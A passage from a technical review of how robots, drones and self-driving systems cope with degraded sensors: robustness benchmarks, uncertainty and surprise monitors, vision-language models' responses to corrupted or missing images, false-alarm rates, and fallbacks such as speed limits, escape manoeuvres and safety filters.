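MoME's router detects missing sensors much better than degraded ones. When the lidar is missing, it sends 92% of candidates to the camera decoder. In simulated fog, it sends 99% to the joint decoder, compared with 94% in clear conditions. That may still be the right choice, since MoME scores 67.9 in fog, but its robustness there can't come from avoiding a degraded sensor.

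### Damaged data from both sensors

*MultiCorrupt* applies ten kinds of damage to nuScenes, each at three strengths. The table gives the share of the clean score that five detectors keep, averaged over the strengths. The score combines mAP with errors in each object's position, size, orientation and speed.

| Detector | Fog | Snow | Missing camera frames | Fewer lidar beams | Misaligned sensors | All ten |
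|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 81% | 83% | 97% | 79% | 81% | 87% |
| SparseFusion | 77% | 77% | 95% | 69% | 71% | 83% |
| BEVFusion | 75% | 77% | 97% | 68% | 71% | 83% |
| TransFusion | 75% | 75% | 99% | 63% | 69% | 82% |
| DeepInteraction | 58% | 76% | 84% | 66% | 73% | 80% |

Here too, the detectors depend more on lidar than on cameras. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute DeepInteraction's poor result to mixing data from the two sensors early and equally, which lets errors in either one affect the whole system. Of the five detectors, they describe only CMT as trained with missing sensors. They think this training helps, but say it needs testing on other designs.

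More recent results suggest that weather can do far more harm than noise in one sensor. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-lidar detector called Focals Conv-F on KITTI-C, another set of recorded drives with 20 kinds of corruption added. The detector's average precision for cars was 85.9% on clean data and about 81% with Gaussian noise in either sensor. It fell to 45% in fog, 42% in rain and 35% in snow.

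They then added small networks that correct the camera and lidar features just before fusion, without retraining the rest of the detector. This raised the scores to 60% in fog, 62% in rain and 55% in snow, with no loss on clean data. Another design, RoboFusion, has published scores of about 85% in all three conditions, but Thai and colleagues treat such figures only as context because the test set-ups differ.

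Radar is the obvious sensor to add for fog. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026) studied vehicles that share what they detect. Replacing degraded lidar with a radar that also measures height and speed brought substantial gains in fog and rain. Most of the tests used simulated data, and some used recordings from trucks. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* notes that many tests of lidar-radar fusion use the same types of weather for training and evaluation, so they show little about how a system would handle unfamiliar weather.

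### A drone with damaged depth images

None of these scores measures whether a machine avoids collisions. A detector loses points for missing a parked car on a side street, even though that may not affect safety. Briefly missing a pedestrian ahead can cause a crash without lowering its average score much.

Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements*, tested a complete control loop in which a drone uses a depth image and a grayscale image to fly across a room full of obstacles. One network compresses both images into 64 numbers. It is trained to reconstruct the full depth image from these numbers even when patches of the depth input are missing, which encourages it to infer depth from the grayscale image. A second network, with a recurrent memory, learns by trial and error to fly using these numbers and the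 drone's own motion.

The comparison drone used only depth images and trained only on clean ones. In the corrupted tests, patches covered half of each depth image, while the grayscale image stayed clean.

| Depth image | Obstacles | Depth only: reached goal | Depth only: crashed | Both images: reached goal | Both images: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| Clean | 10 | 91% | 5% | 78% | 20% |
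| Clean | 20 | 75% | 16% | 67% | 30% |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0.3% | 27% | 86% | 9% |
| Corrupted | 10 | 0% | 42% | 68% | 30% |
| Corrupted | 20 | 0% | 53% | 33% | 61% |

When depth was corrupted, the drone with both images succeeded much more often than the depth-only drone, but it did not consistently crash less. With ten obstacles, it crashed less often than the depth-only drone when depth was corrupted but nearly four times as often when depth was clean. By these figures, it would crash less overall only if depth was corrupted in more than 55% of flights. With 20 obstacles, it crashed more often in both conditions. The depth-only drone frequently ran out of time instead, which counts as a failure but damages nothing.

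Sawant and colleagues suggest that the new drone does worse than the depth-only drone with clean depth because its two images have to share the 64 numbers that the depth-only drone uses for one. Their study doesn't show how much of the new drone's gain with corrupted depth comes from the second image, because they didn't train a depth-only drone on corrupted depth.

They also flew a real drone through seven arrangements of panels in a 28 m corridor. They turned off the depth camera's infrared projector, which degraded an average of 25% to 30% of the depth pixels, and up to 61% at peak. The drone reached its goal in all seven reported flights. This result is encouraging, but seven successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 65%, and the researchers did not fly the comparison drone.

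### Driving with damaged sensors

Tao and colleagues built a driving network, VG-SAF, that estimates the reliability of each part of the camera and lidar data. Their training software adds simulated faults, such as mud on the lens or a blocked lidar sector, and records the location and severity of the damage. The network learns to predict this damage from the sensor data. It then gives less weight to unreliable regions and adjusts how much it relies on each sensor.

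They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction.

| Method | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the corrupted sensor | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser (weights from feature content) | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
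| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Adding a clean sensor to a corrupted one did not help when the two were weighted equally. It appeared to lower the score, but scores varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, so the drop could be chance. VG-SAF's advantage over TransFuser is larger, but with a corrupted camera, violations still cut its score roughly in half (an infraction factor of 0.51).

The trust values for the two sensors must add up to one, so they can't both fall when both sensors are bad. In a test where damage to both increased together, the trust value for lidar fell sharply, but the value for the equally damaged camera rose. Tao and colleagues therefore have the network output a separate estimate of its overall uncertainty about the planned path.

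A test of a full industrial system showed an even stronger dependence on lidar. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated sensor faults in Baidu's Apollo driving software. For each fault, they ran 100 traffic scenarios and searched for the settings most likely to cause problems. The table gives the average number of safety violations, excluding those that also occurred without the fault.

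| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted sensor | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Shifted sensor | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Because the software searched for harmful settings, these numbers are not failure rates for ordinary driving. "Violations" include collisions and red-light offences, but also blocking traffic or failing to reach the destination, so a safe stop could count as a violation.

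Detection scores can't replace driving tests, because a large loss of detections doesn't necessarily cause a similar number of accidents. In one comparison, simulated fog in both sensors caused only 0.3 violations per 100 driving scenarios, whereas fog nearly halved the detection score in KITTI-C. The fog in the driving scenarios may have been thinner, and the software was different.

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes as other road users. They succeeded in 60% of cases with a partly covered camera lens, about 80% with a tilted or shifted lidar, and 92% with a strong light shining on both sensors. These cases had all failed in simulation, so the results support the simulator but don't show how likely failure is on the road.

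### The case against more sensors

Each additional sensor makes conflicting readings more likely. Three independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time disagree 27% of the time, compared with 18% for two. A car that brakes at every conflict risks a rear-end collision, and one that learns to ignore conflicts loses the protection of the extra sensor. Defenders of Tesla's decision to remove radar from its cars often make this argument.

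Measurements from different sensors also have to be aligned in position and time, and they can be misaligned even when each sensor works properly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists vibration that shifts sensors relative to each other, temperature changes that disrupt radar calibration, and timing errors between data streams. A 3-degree rotational misalignment, the largest in *MultiCorrupt*, shifts the apparent position of an object 50 m away by 2.6 m to the side. If two readings are taken a tenth of a second apart, a car approaching at 30 m per second appears in two places 3 m apart.

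More sensors also add expense, weight, power use and computation, all of which are limited on a small drone. Some of the extra computation is avoidable. MoME's router adds 4 milliseconds to a 270-millisecond processing time, while running all three decoders every time adds 40 milliseconds.

A second kind of sensor helps less when the same conditions impair both, as fog can with a camera and a lidar. Radar shares fewer of the camera's weaknesses, but its coarser data may be too poor for the car to drive on alone. All the sensors may also depend on the same computer, power supply and fusion network, and a fault in any of these can disable them all, even in perfect weather.

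## Can a controller tell that its perception has degraded?

Several of the remedies so far require information about which sensor is unreliable. Skand and colleagues' masked controllers relied on a correct flag for every failed sensor, and the Kalman filter in fog needed a new noise setting. *Degradation detection* supplies this information by checking whether the sensors are still good enough for the controller.

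### Two kinds of uncertainty

A controller can be unsure for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data. In dense fog, an image is consistent with both a free lane and a blocked one, and training on more images like it would not resolve the ambiguity. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of training experience, and relevant examples reduce it. Sensor faults can cause either or both.

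| Situation | Uncertainty from the data | Uncertainty from lack of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road, similar to the training roads | Low | Low |
| Dense fog, with plenty of fog in training | High | Low |
| Clear road with red tarmac, new to the network | Low | High |
| Thick mud on the lens, new to the network | High | High |

A monitor that measures only unfamiliarity raises a false alarm on the red tarmac and misses the familiar fog. Adding fog to the training data can therefore stop it from flagging fog, even though the fog is just as hard to see through.

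A network can learn to estimate the first kind of uncertainty by outputting a spread with each prediction. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) points out that these estimates can become unreliable on inputs far from the training data. The spread may therefore be too small when mud covers the sensor.

### What a monitor can measure

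| Signal | What the monitor compares | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Sharpness, contrast, brightness or noise with normal values | A camera knocked out of line that still takes sharp pictures |
| Disagreement among networks | The outputs of networks trained separately for the same task | A fault that misleads them all in the same way |
| Prediction error | The new observation with a forecast of it | A frozen picture of a scene that was not expected to change |
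| Disagreement between sensors | Two measurements of the same thing | Fog that impairs both |
| Unfamiliarity | The new observation with those in the training data | Familiar fog |

Image-quality measures, such as the gate in the LIBERO-MAX repair experiment, take little compute and require no information about the controller. But they can flag images that aren't degraded, because a blank white wall also has little contrast and a night scene is dark even through a clean lens.

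Comparing several networks can reveal degraded perception because their behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance in training. Two networks trained on the same clear-weather recordings will steer alike in clear weather but may steer differently when the lens is muddy. But they can also make the same mistake, and Keller and colleagues note that separately trained networks often converge to similar functions.

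A monitor can detect degradation much more reliably by combining prediction errors from several readings. The filter from the first section, set for clear air, predicts that the squared mismatch between forecast and reading will average 5 m² (4 from its estimate and 1 from the sensor). In fog the average is 40 m². Suppose the monitor divides each squared mismatch by 5 and adds up the results from ten independent occasions. The total exceeds 29.6 about 96% of the time in fog, but only 0.1% of the time in clear air.

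Comparing sensors has the weakness already seen with fog, and camera-only cars such as Tesla's have no second kind of sensor to compare.

### Rejecting the sensors that cause surprise

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, built a monitor from a *world model*, a network that forecasts the next observation. They used DreamerV3, whose world model summarizes the past in a hidden state *h*. From *h* alone, it predicts a distribution for *z*, a compact description of the present scene. After the observation *x* arrives, it computes a second distribution for *z* that also takes *x* into account. The surprise is the divergence between the two:

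surprise = KL( q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) )

The same formula applies to the distance filter, whose forecast is a gap of 20 m. With the clear-air setting, a reading of 20 m gives a surprise of 0.4 nats, and a reading of 26 m gives 3.3 nats. With the fog setting, the same 26 m reading gives only 0.05 nats, because the filter gives it very little weight. Low surprise can therefore mean either that a reading matched the forecast or that it had almost no effect on the estimate.

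At each step, the algorithm chooses which sensors to use:

1. Blank out all sensors but one, compute the surprise, and repeat for each sensor.
2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Blank them out one after another in that order, and recompute the surprise each time.
4. Choose the action from whichever version of the input caused the least surprise.

With seven sensors, this takes about 14 evaluations instead of the 128 needed to try every combination, and it usually performed about as well in the tests. The researchers hide random sensors during training because blanking a sensor would otherwise cause surprise by itself.

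They tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks that records collisions and other safety violations as a "cost". The robot had three overlapping camera views, and the faults were noise, flickering brightness, glare and blocked patches. The surprise method maintained its reward best across these faults. Its ratio of reward to cost was competitive with the other methods but not consistently better. The ratio is a weak measure of safety, since a robot that earns ten times the reward with ten times the collisions has the same ratio.

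In the CARLA driving simulator, Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted up to five sensors while the car dealt with a stop sign, a right turn or a four-lane road. The ordinary DreamerV3 agent's reward often fell to near or below zero as more sensors failed. An agent trained with random masking, but with no way to choose which sensors to mask, was steadier but still did worse with glare and delayed images. With the surprise method, reward fell only mildly in most cases, though delayed images were harder for every method.

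Every multi-sensor experiment left at least one sensor undegraded, so none tested the common-cause failures that make fog dangerous, in which one condition degrades all the sensors at once. The CARLA sensors also include several overhead maps drawn by the simulator, one of which shows all the available information about the scene. An agent that still has such a map after its camera fails loses little information. A real car must build the map from its cameras and lidar, so a fault in those would usually degrade the map too.

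A real event can also produce high surprise in a world model. If a child runs into the road and only the camera detects it, the camera's input may be the most surprising, and the algorithm may blank it out. The driving experiments tested sensor faults but not unexpected road events, so they don't show how often this would happen.

A controller with only one sensor can't switch to another when that sensor degrades, but it can detect the problem from its world model's error in reconstructing the image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent ignores the image and acts on its own forecast until an acceptable image arrives. This helped in the CARLA driving simulator, but the share of corrupted images mattered more than how badly each one was corrupted, which makes sense because the forecast becomes more uncertain the longer the agent goes without an acceptable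 image.

They also compared two other ways to decide which images to reject. One was surprise, and the other was a classifier trained on 200,000 images, with and without Gaussian noise. The table gives the reward on the four-lane road with 75% of the images corrupted.

| Fault | Noise classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked patches | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
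| Flickering brightness or contrast | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

Rewards varied widely, with spreads of about 130 to 630 points, but the pattern is clear for glare and flicker. A detector trained on one fault can be excellent at detecting that fault and do more harm than good on another. Surprise never did very well, but its worst failures were milder.

### Measuring unfamiliarity in a robot arm

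A VLA usually has no world model to measure surprise with. Keller and colleagues instead compare each new observation with those in the training demonstrations. They use the features that the VLA already computes, so the monitor requires no retraining and doesn't change the robot's actions. The similarity between two sets of features *z* and *z′* is

k(z, z′) = exp(−distance² ÷ 2ℓ²)

which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, with *ℓ* setting how quickly. The uncertainty score is

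u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

where *Z* contains the stored training features, *K* holds their similarities to each other, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. With a single stored example, this is almost exactly 1 − k². A similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. The matrix *K* keeps the score from counting near-duplicate examples as separate evidence.

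Keller and colleagues tested this score on SmolVLA, a small VLA, in simulated LIBERO tasks. One version of the score uses features close to the action output, and others use a single input, such as the wrist camera. They compared these versions with the disagreement between two separately trained VLAs, using *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen altered observation scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

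| Change before the robot moves | Features near the action output | Two VLAs | Best single-input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist image black | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Main camera moved 4 cm and turned 6° | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Light at 40% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Target 75% hidden | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian image noise | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Reported hand position off by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

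The last row matters because errors in the hand position were among the most harmful faults in LIBERO-MOR. The overall scores barely detected the error, but the score based only on the robot's own body sensors always did. Detection may be harder once the arm is moving, because the hand then passes through many positions and a shifted one might not look unusual.

Timing matters for a frozen camera too. When the wrist image froze partway through a task, the score for that camera stayed at chance (0.48), presumably because each frozen image looked like an ordinary training image. The overall scores were 0.65 to 0.70.

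An unfamiliar observation is not necessarily harmful. Changes that the scores detected more easily tended to reduce the robot's success more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. However, mild image noise raised the wrist-camera score but caused no observed loss of success. Among the changes that the score near the action output detected almost perfectly, results ranged from a loss of less than 20 percentage points to complete failure. Some changes to the scene were only moderately detectable but reduced success by about 40 percentage points.

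In a second test, each task's average uncertainty had a similar rank correlation with failure, of up to 0.77 across the ten LIBERO tasks. But the number of training demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82, so the uncertainty scores had mostly identified which tasks the robot had practised.

### Sending uncertain cases to a supervisor

An uncertainty score is useful if it picks out the cases where help would make a difference. Keller and colleagues tested this with a second SmolVLA as the supervisor, trained on the same demonstrations but with random alterations such as dimmed or missing images and reworded instructions. Both models succeeded in 79% of unaltered cases. In altered cases, the supervisor succeeded in 71% and the ordinary model in 58%.

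How much referral helped depended on the fault. When the wrist camera's image was black, the ordinary model always failed, while the supervisor succeeded half the time. Moving the main camera hurt both about equally, so referral helped little. When the target was partly hidden, the supervisor did 9 points worse than the ordinary model.

Ranking cases within each task by the score near the action output achieved 46% of the improvement that perfect hindsight would have given over referring cases to the supervisor at random. Ranking by disagreement between two VLAs achieved 40%. With the better score, the ordinary model could keep about 76% of the cases while overall success stayed within two points of referring every case. On LIBERO's usual starting positions, without added faults, the same score achieved only 11% of the possible improvement within tasks, partly because much of the variation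 in success there was random.

The supervisor had trained on the same kinds of alteration used in the test, so it might do no better than the ordinary model on a new kind of fault. It also took over before the robot moved. Handing a half-finished task to a person would be harder, and the experiment did not measure the downsides of interrupting one.

### Do models that explain themselves mention a bad image?

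A vision-language model can describe a scene and explain its answers, so it could in principle report that the camera is dirty. That would be easier to act on than an uncertainty score. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong et al., 2025) tested this with DriveBench, a set of about 20,500 questions on driving scenes. The study gave twelve models clean images, images with 15 kinds of corruption, and completely black images.

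The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how nearby road users were moving. Each question had three options, so guessing would average 33%. People answered 93% of the questions correctly when the images were clean.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
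| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o did no worse without visual information. The questions specified the camera and the object's coordinates, and the models could often guess the answer from these and from what usually happens on a road. Xie and colleagues had rebalanced the answers because "going straight" was correct for 78.6% of the original questions about the car's own movement, but enough clues remained for the models to guess. A score that barely falls when the images are corrupted may therefore mean only that the model was making little use of them.

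A model that responds to a black image by saying it can't see anything gets no marks, although this is the right answer. Some of the scores below 33% may come from such replies, so the lowest scores in the table don't necessarily indicate the worst behavior.

The models rarely mentioned a fault unless the question mentioned one. When Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, some answers were that the image was too poor to judge, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points in darkness and 9 in fog. They conclude that the models have some awareness of corruption but report it only when prompted. The wording alone could also have made the models more hesitant. Asking about snow when the image is clear would help separate the two explanations.

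When asked directly for the type of fault, the smaller Qwen2-VL identified 77% of the weather conditions but only 23% of the sensor failures. LLaVA-1.5 identified 62% to 70% of the weather conditions, depending on its size, yet it answered "going ahead" to the driving questions under every corruption. A model can therefore identify fog without changing its driving decision, which does not meet the first section's definition of recognition.

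All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but later ones have shown similar problems. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with questions about images that were never attached. On average, the models described details of the missing image with full confidence more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Models answered less accurately when told that they had no image and should guess, which suggests that falsely assuming an image is present changes how they answer. The questions covered general and medical subjects rather than driving, and a missing image is a different fault from a dirty lens.

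*Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that a model's answers about missing images can be recognized from its internal representations. If that also holds for damaged images, a monitor could use those representations to detect degraded perception without relying on what the model writes.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models with up to 10 billion parameters under glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens. It measured the models' confidence in their answers, not whether the models mentioned the fault. On 1,117 questions about scenes from several cameras, glare did the most damage to three of the models. The *calibration error* in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

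| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 23.8 | 22.0 |

Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by almost a third in glare, but its average confidence was about 93%, compared with 92% on clean images, assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level. In that case, a safety system that slowed the car only when this confidence dropped would not have slowed it. Alpamayo, which NVIDIA designed for driving, was better calibrated. But a separate uncertainty score that Mammen and colleagues computed for it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 on clean images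 and 0.55 in glare.

On another set of questions, which depend more on knowledge of traffic rules, accuracy hardly changed under any fault, much as in DriveBench. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) uses recordings from real bad weather to test more directly whether models can find conflicts between sensors and judge what each sensor can observe.

### When most alarms are false

When faults are rare, most of a good monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the minutes in which perception is degraded and falsely flags 1% of the good ones. If perception is degraded in one minute in 1,000, 100,000 minutes of driving contain 100 degraded minutes and 99,900 good ones. The monitor flags 95 of the degraded minutes and 999 of the good ones, so about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are correct.

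| Degraded minutes | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |

A laboratory test with equal numbers of clean and degraded images corresponds to the bottom row, so we can learn little from it about how trustworthy an alarm would be on an ordinary day. The monitor could also use the weather forecast. If fog is forecast and degradation is likely in one minute in ten, the same alarm is far more credible than on a clear afternoon.

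An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response does little harm. Suppose slowing down prevents the harm from a minute of degraded perception. Slowing at every alarm is then worthwhile if that harm is more than about 10.5 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily. An emergency stop on a motorway would require a much more reliable alarm. A person who has to take over at every alarm may also become inattentive after ten false ones.

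Requiring two monitors to agree would help if their errors were independent. With two monitors as good as the one in the example, about 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones would remain. But low sun at a tunnel exit could trigger both monitors even if the controller can cope with it.

The example also assumes a better monitor than most of those measured here. Keller and colleagues' score near the action output had an AUROC of 0.84 for dim light. If the scores for clean and dim images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images catches only about 18% of dim ones. Catching 95% at that threshold would take an AUROC of about 0.998. A monitor that combines many images over a minute could do better, as the ten distance readings did, but only to the extent that errors are independent across images. For example, a harmless patch of red tarmac that looks unfamiliar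 in one image will probably look unfamiliar in the next hundred.

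## What should a controller do once it knows that it cannot see well?

Detecting degraded perception prevents an accident only if the machine then does something safer. This safer action is its *fallback*, and the right one depends on how much the machine can still see and what is around it. The table lists the usual fallbacks, from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | Example | What it needs to be safe |
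|---|---|---|
| Widen the margins | Leave more room to the car ahead | A good estimate of the new error, and space to spare |
| Slow down | Drive at 19 m/s instead of 30 | An early alarm, and traffic behind that can slow down too |
| Move to see better | Edge out past a parked van | A first movement that is safe on present information |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Walk by touch when the camera fails | Sensors that the fault has spared |
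| Stop | Pull onto the hard shoulder | A safe place, and enough perception to reach it |
| Hand over to a person | Alert a driver or a remote operator | Someone who is ready, has time to act, and can see more than the machine |

Handing control to a person comes last because it depends on the other fallbacks. If the person needs five seconds to understand the scene, a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m in that time, so it needs another fallback to keep it safe until the person acts. A remote operator watching the same foggy camera image also sees no better than the car does.

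### How fast can the car go?

A car that can see only a short distance should be able to stop within that distance. If it reacts in *t* seconds and brakes at *a*, its stopping distance from speed *v* is

d = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 15 m before it brakes and 75 m while braking, 90 m in all. If fog cuts reliable detection to 40 m, the highest safe speed is about 19 m/s (69 km/h).

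| Detection range | Highest safe speed, dry road (6 m/s²) | Wet road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 30.0 m/s | 21.8 m/s |
| 40 m | 19.1 m/s | 14.1 m/s |
| 20 m | 12.8 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 8.4 m/s | 6.4 m/s |

If the car stays at 30 m/s in the fog and a stationary obstacle appears 40 m ahead, it has only 25 m left for braking and hits the obstacle at 24.5 m/s. The table also assumes a stationary obstacle. Two such cars approaching each other in one lane share the 40 m, so each can drive at no more than 12.8 m/s if they are to stop in time.

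Slowing down takes distance as well. Braking gently at 2 m/s², the car travels 134 m while slowing from 30 to 19 m/s, and the whole way it is going too fast for how far it can see. If the monitor needs two seconds of images to recognise fog, the car travels another 60 m before it starts to brake.

### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers call the safest state that a vehicle in trouble can reach a *minimal risk condition*. For a car, this is often a stop. But *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that simply stopping doesn't necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that a car has to take its surroundings into account.

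Suppose a second car follows through the same fog at 30 m/s, with the same brakes and reaction time, and first sees the car ahead from 40 m away. If the car ahead is travelling at 19 m/s, the follower can match its speed with about 25 m to spare. If the car ahead has stopped in the lane, the follower hits it at 24.5 m/s.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what should happen after a self-driving car has stopped, treats stopping in a motorway lane as usually unsafe and the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop. If a fault stops the car in the lane, a remote operator should check whether it can still drive to the shoulder. Moving it is also risky, because a faulty car may swerve into the next lane and stop somewhere worse.

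An aeroplane can't stop in flight, because its wings need airspeed to keep it up. A drone with rotors can hover, but only while its battery lasts and it can hold its position, which is difficult if the failed sensor measures position.

### Planning for a sudden loss of sight

A machine can prepare for blindness by never entering a situation from which it could not escape blind. Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, turned this into a calculation for a vehicle and one moving obstacle:

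1. From the obstacle's last known position, compute everywhere it could be at each later moment. A pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 10 m after five seconds.
2. Enlarge that region by the size of the vehicle and the obstacle.
3. Working backwards in time, find every starting position and heading from which the vehicle can avoid the growing region without another look. These form the *eyes-closed safety kernel*.
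4. Stay inside the kernel while the sensors work. If they fail, carry out the escape manoeuvre already computed for that position.

In the worked example, the vehicle moves at up to 4 m/s and the obstacle at up to 3 m/s. Because the vehicle is faster, it can escape blind from any position unless the two already overlap or it is heading towards the obstacle and is too close to turn away. A car trying to keep clear of a faster motorcycle would have a much smaller kernel.

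The guarantee holds only if the vehicle detects the loss of sight instantly and keeps track of its own motion, and the obstacle stays within its assumed speed and turning limits. Looking up the manoeuvre takes milliseconds, but the advance computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the scene, so it is infeasible for a busy junction without simplification.

### Filtering the controller's actions

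The escape manoeuvre takes over completely from the learned controller. A *safety filter* interferes less, because it checks each of the controller's actions and replaces only the unsafe ones, each with the nearest safe action.

Many filters use a *control barrier function* *h*, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows an action *u* in state *x* only if

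ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The machine may approach the boundary of the safe states, but ever more slowly, and at the boundary itself *h* may not fall any further.

For example, suppose a car is approaching a stopped van and must stay at least 5 m away, so *h* is the gap minus 5 m. For simplicity, assume the controller sets the speed directly, and let α be 0.5 × *h* per second. The condition then limits the speed to 0.5 × (gap − 5) m/s, with the gap in metres. The car may travel at up to 10 m/s when the gap is 25 m, and it must be stopped when the gap is 5 m.

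This works only if the gap is right. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added a margin for an estimate x̂ that may be wrong by up to ε:

ḣ(x̂, u) − ε × (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ × ‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The three constants measure how fast the terms of the condition can change with the state. L₁ applies to the machine's motion without control, L₂ to α(h), and L₃ to the effect of the action. In the van example only L₂ is nonzero, and the speed limit becomes 0.5 × (estimated gap − 5 − ε). If the estimate can be off by up to 4 m, the permitted speed at an estimated gap of 25 m drops from 10 to 8 m/s.

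The last term requires a larger margin for stronger actions, because uncertainty about the state also makes an action's effect uncertain. If ε is large enough, making the action stronger cannot satisfy the condition, and the machine is safe only if it would drift towards safety on its own.

Even in the simple example, the car may have no available action that satisfies the filter's condition. With an error of up to 24 m, the limit at an estimated 25 m is −2 m/s, so the car would have to reverse. Dean and colleagues handle cases where it can't with a *slack variable* δ, which relaxes the condition by δ at a penalty of p × δ². With a large enough *p*, the car stops, which is as close as it can get to meeting the condition. The slack variable ensures that the filter always returns an action, but the filter no longer guarantees safety. A large δ could trigger a more drastic fallback.

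They tested the filter on a simulated Segway whose tilt reading was off by a constant 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11 degrees). The Segway left the safe range of tilt and tilting speed with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the added margin. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 images estimated the tilt from a camera. Each comparison shows a single run. The theory also assumes that every reading corresponds to exactly one state, which can hold for a tilted camera but not for fog that hides the road.

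### Getting the margin from data

The filter needs a value for ε. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, obtain it by *conformal prediction*, which turns past errors into a margin without assuming any particular shape for the noise:

1. Collect *n* readings for which the true state is known, and record the error of each estimate.
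2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For an acceptable failure probability *f*, use the error in position (n + 1) × (1 − f), rounded up.

With 99 readings and a failure probability of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the margin. With fewer than 19 readings, the method can't give a finite margin for a 5% failure probability.

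The size of the error may depend on the machine's position, which is known only approximately. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure at a grid of positions, take the largest margin, and add an allowance for the positions between grid points.

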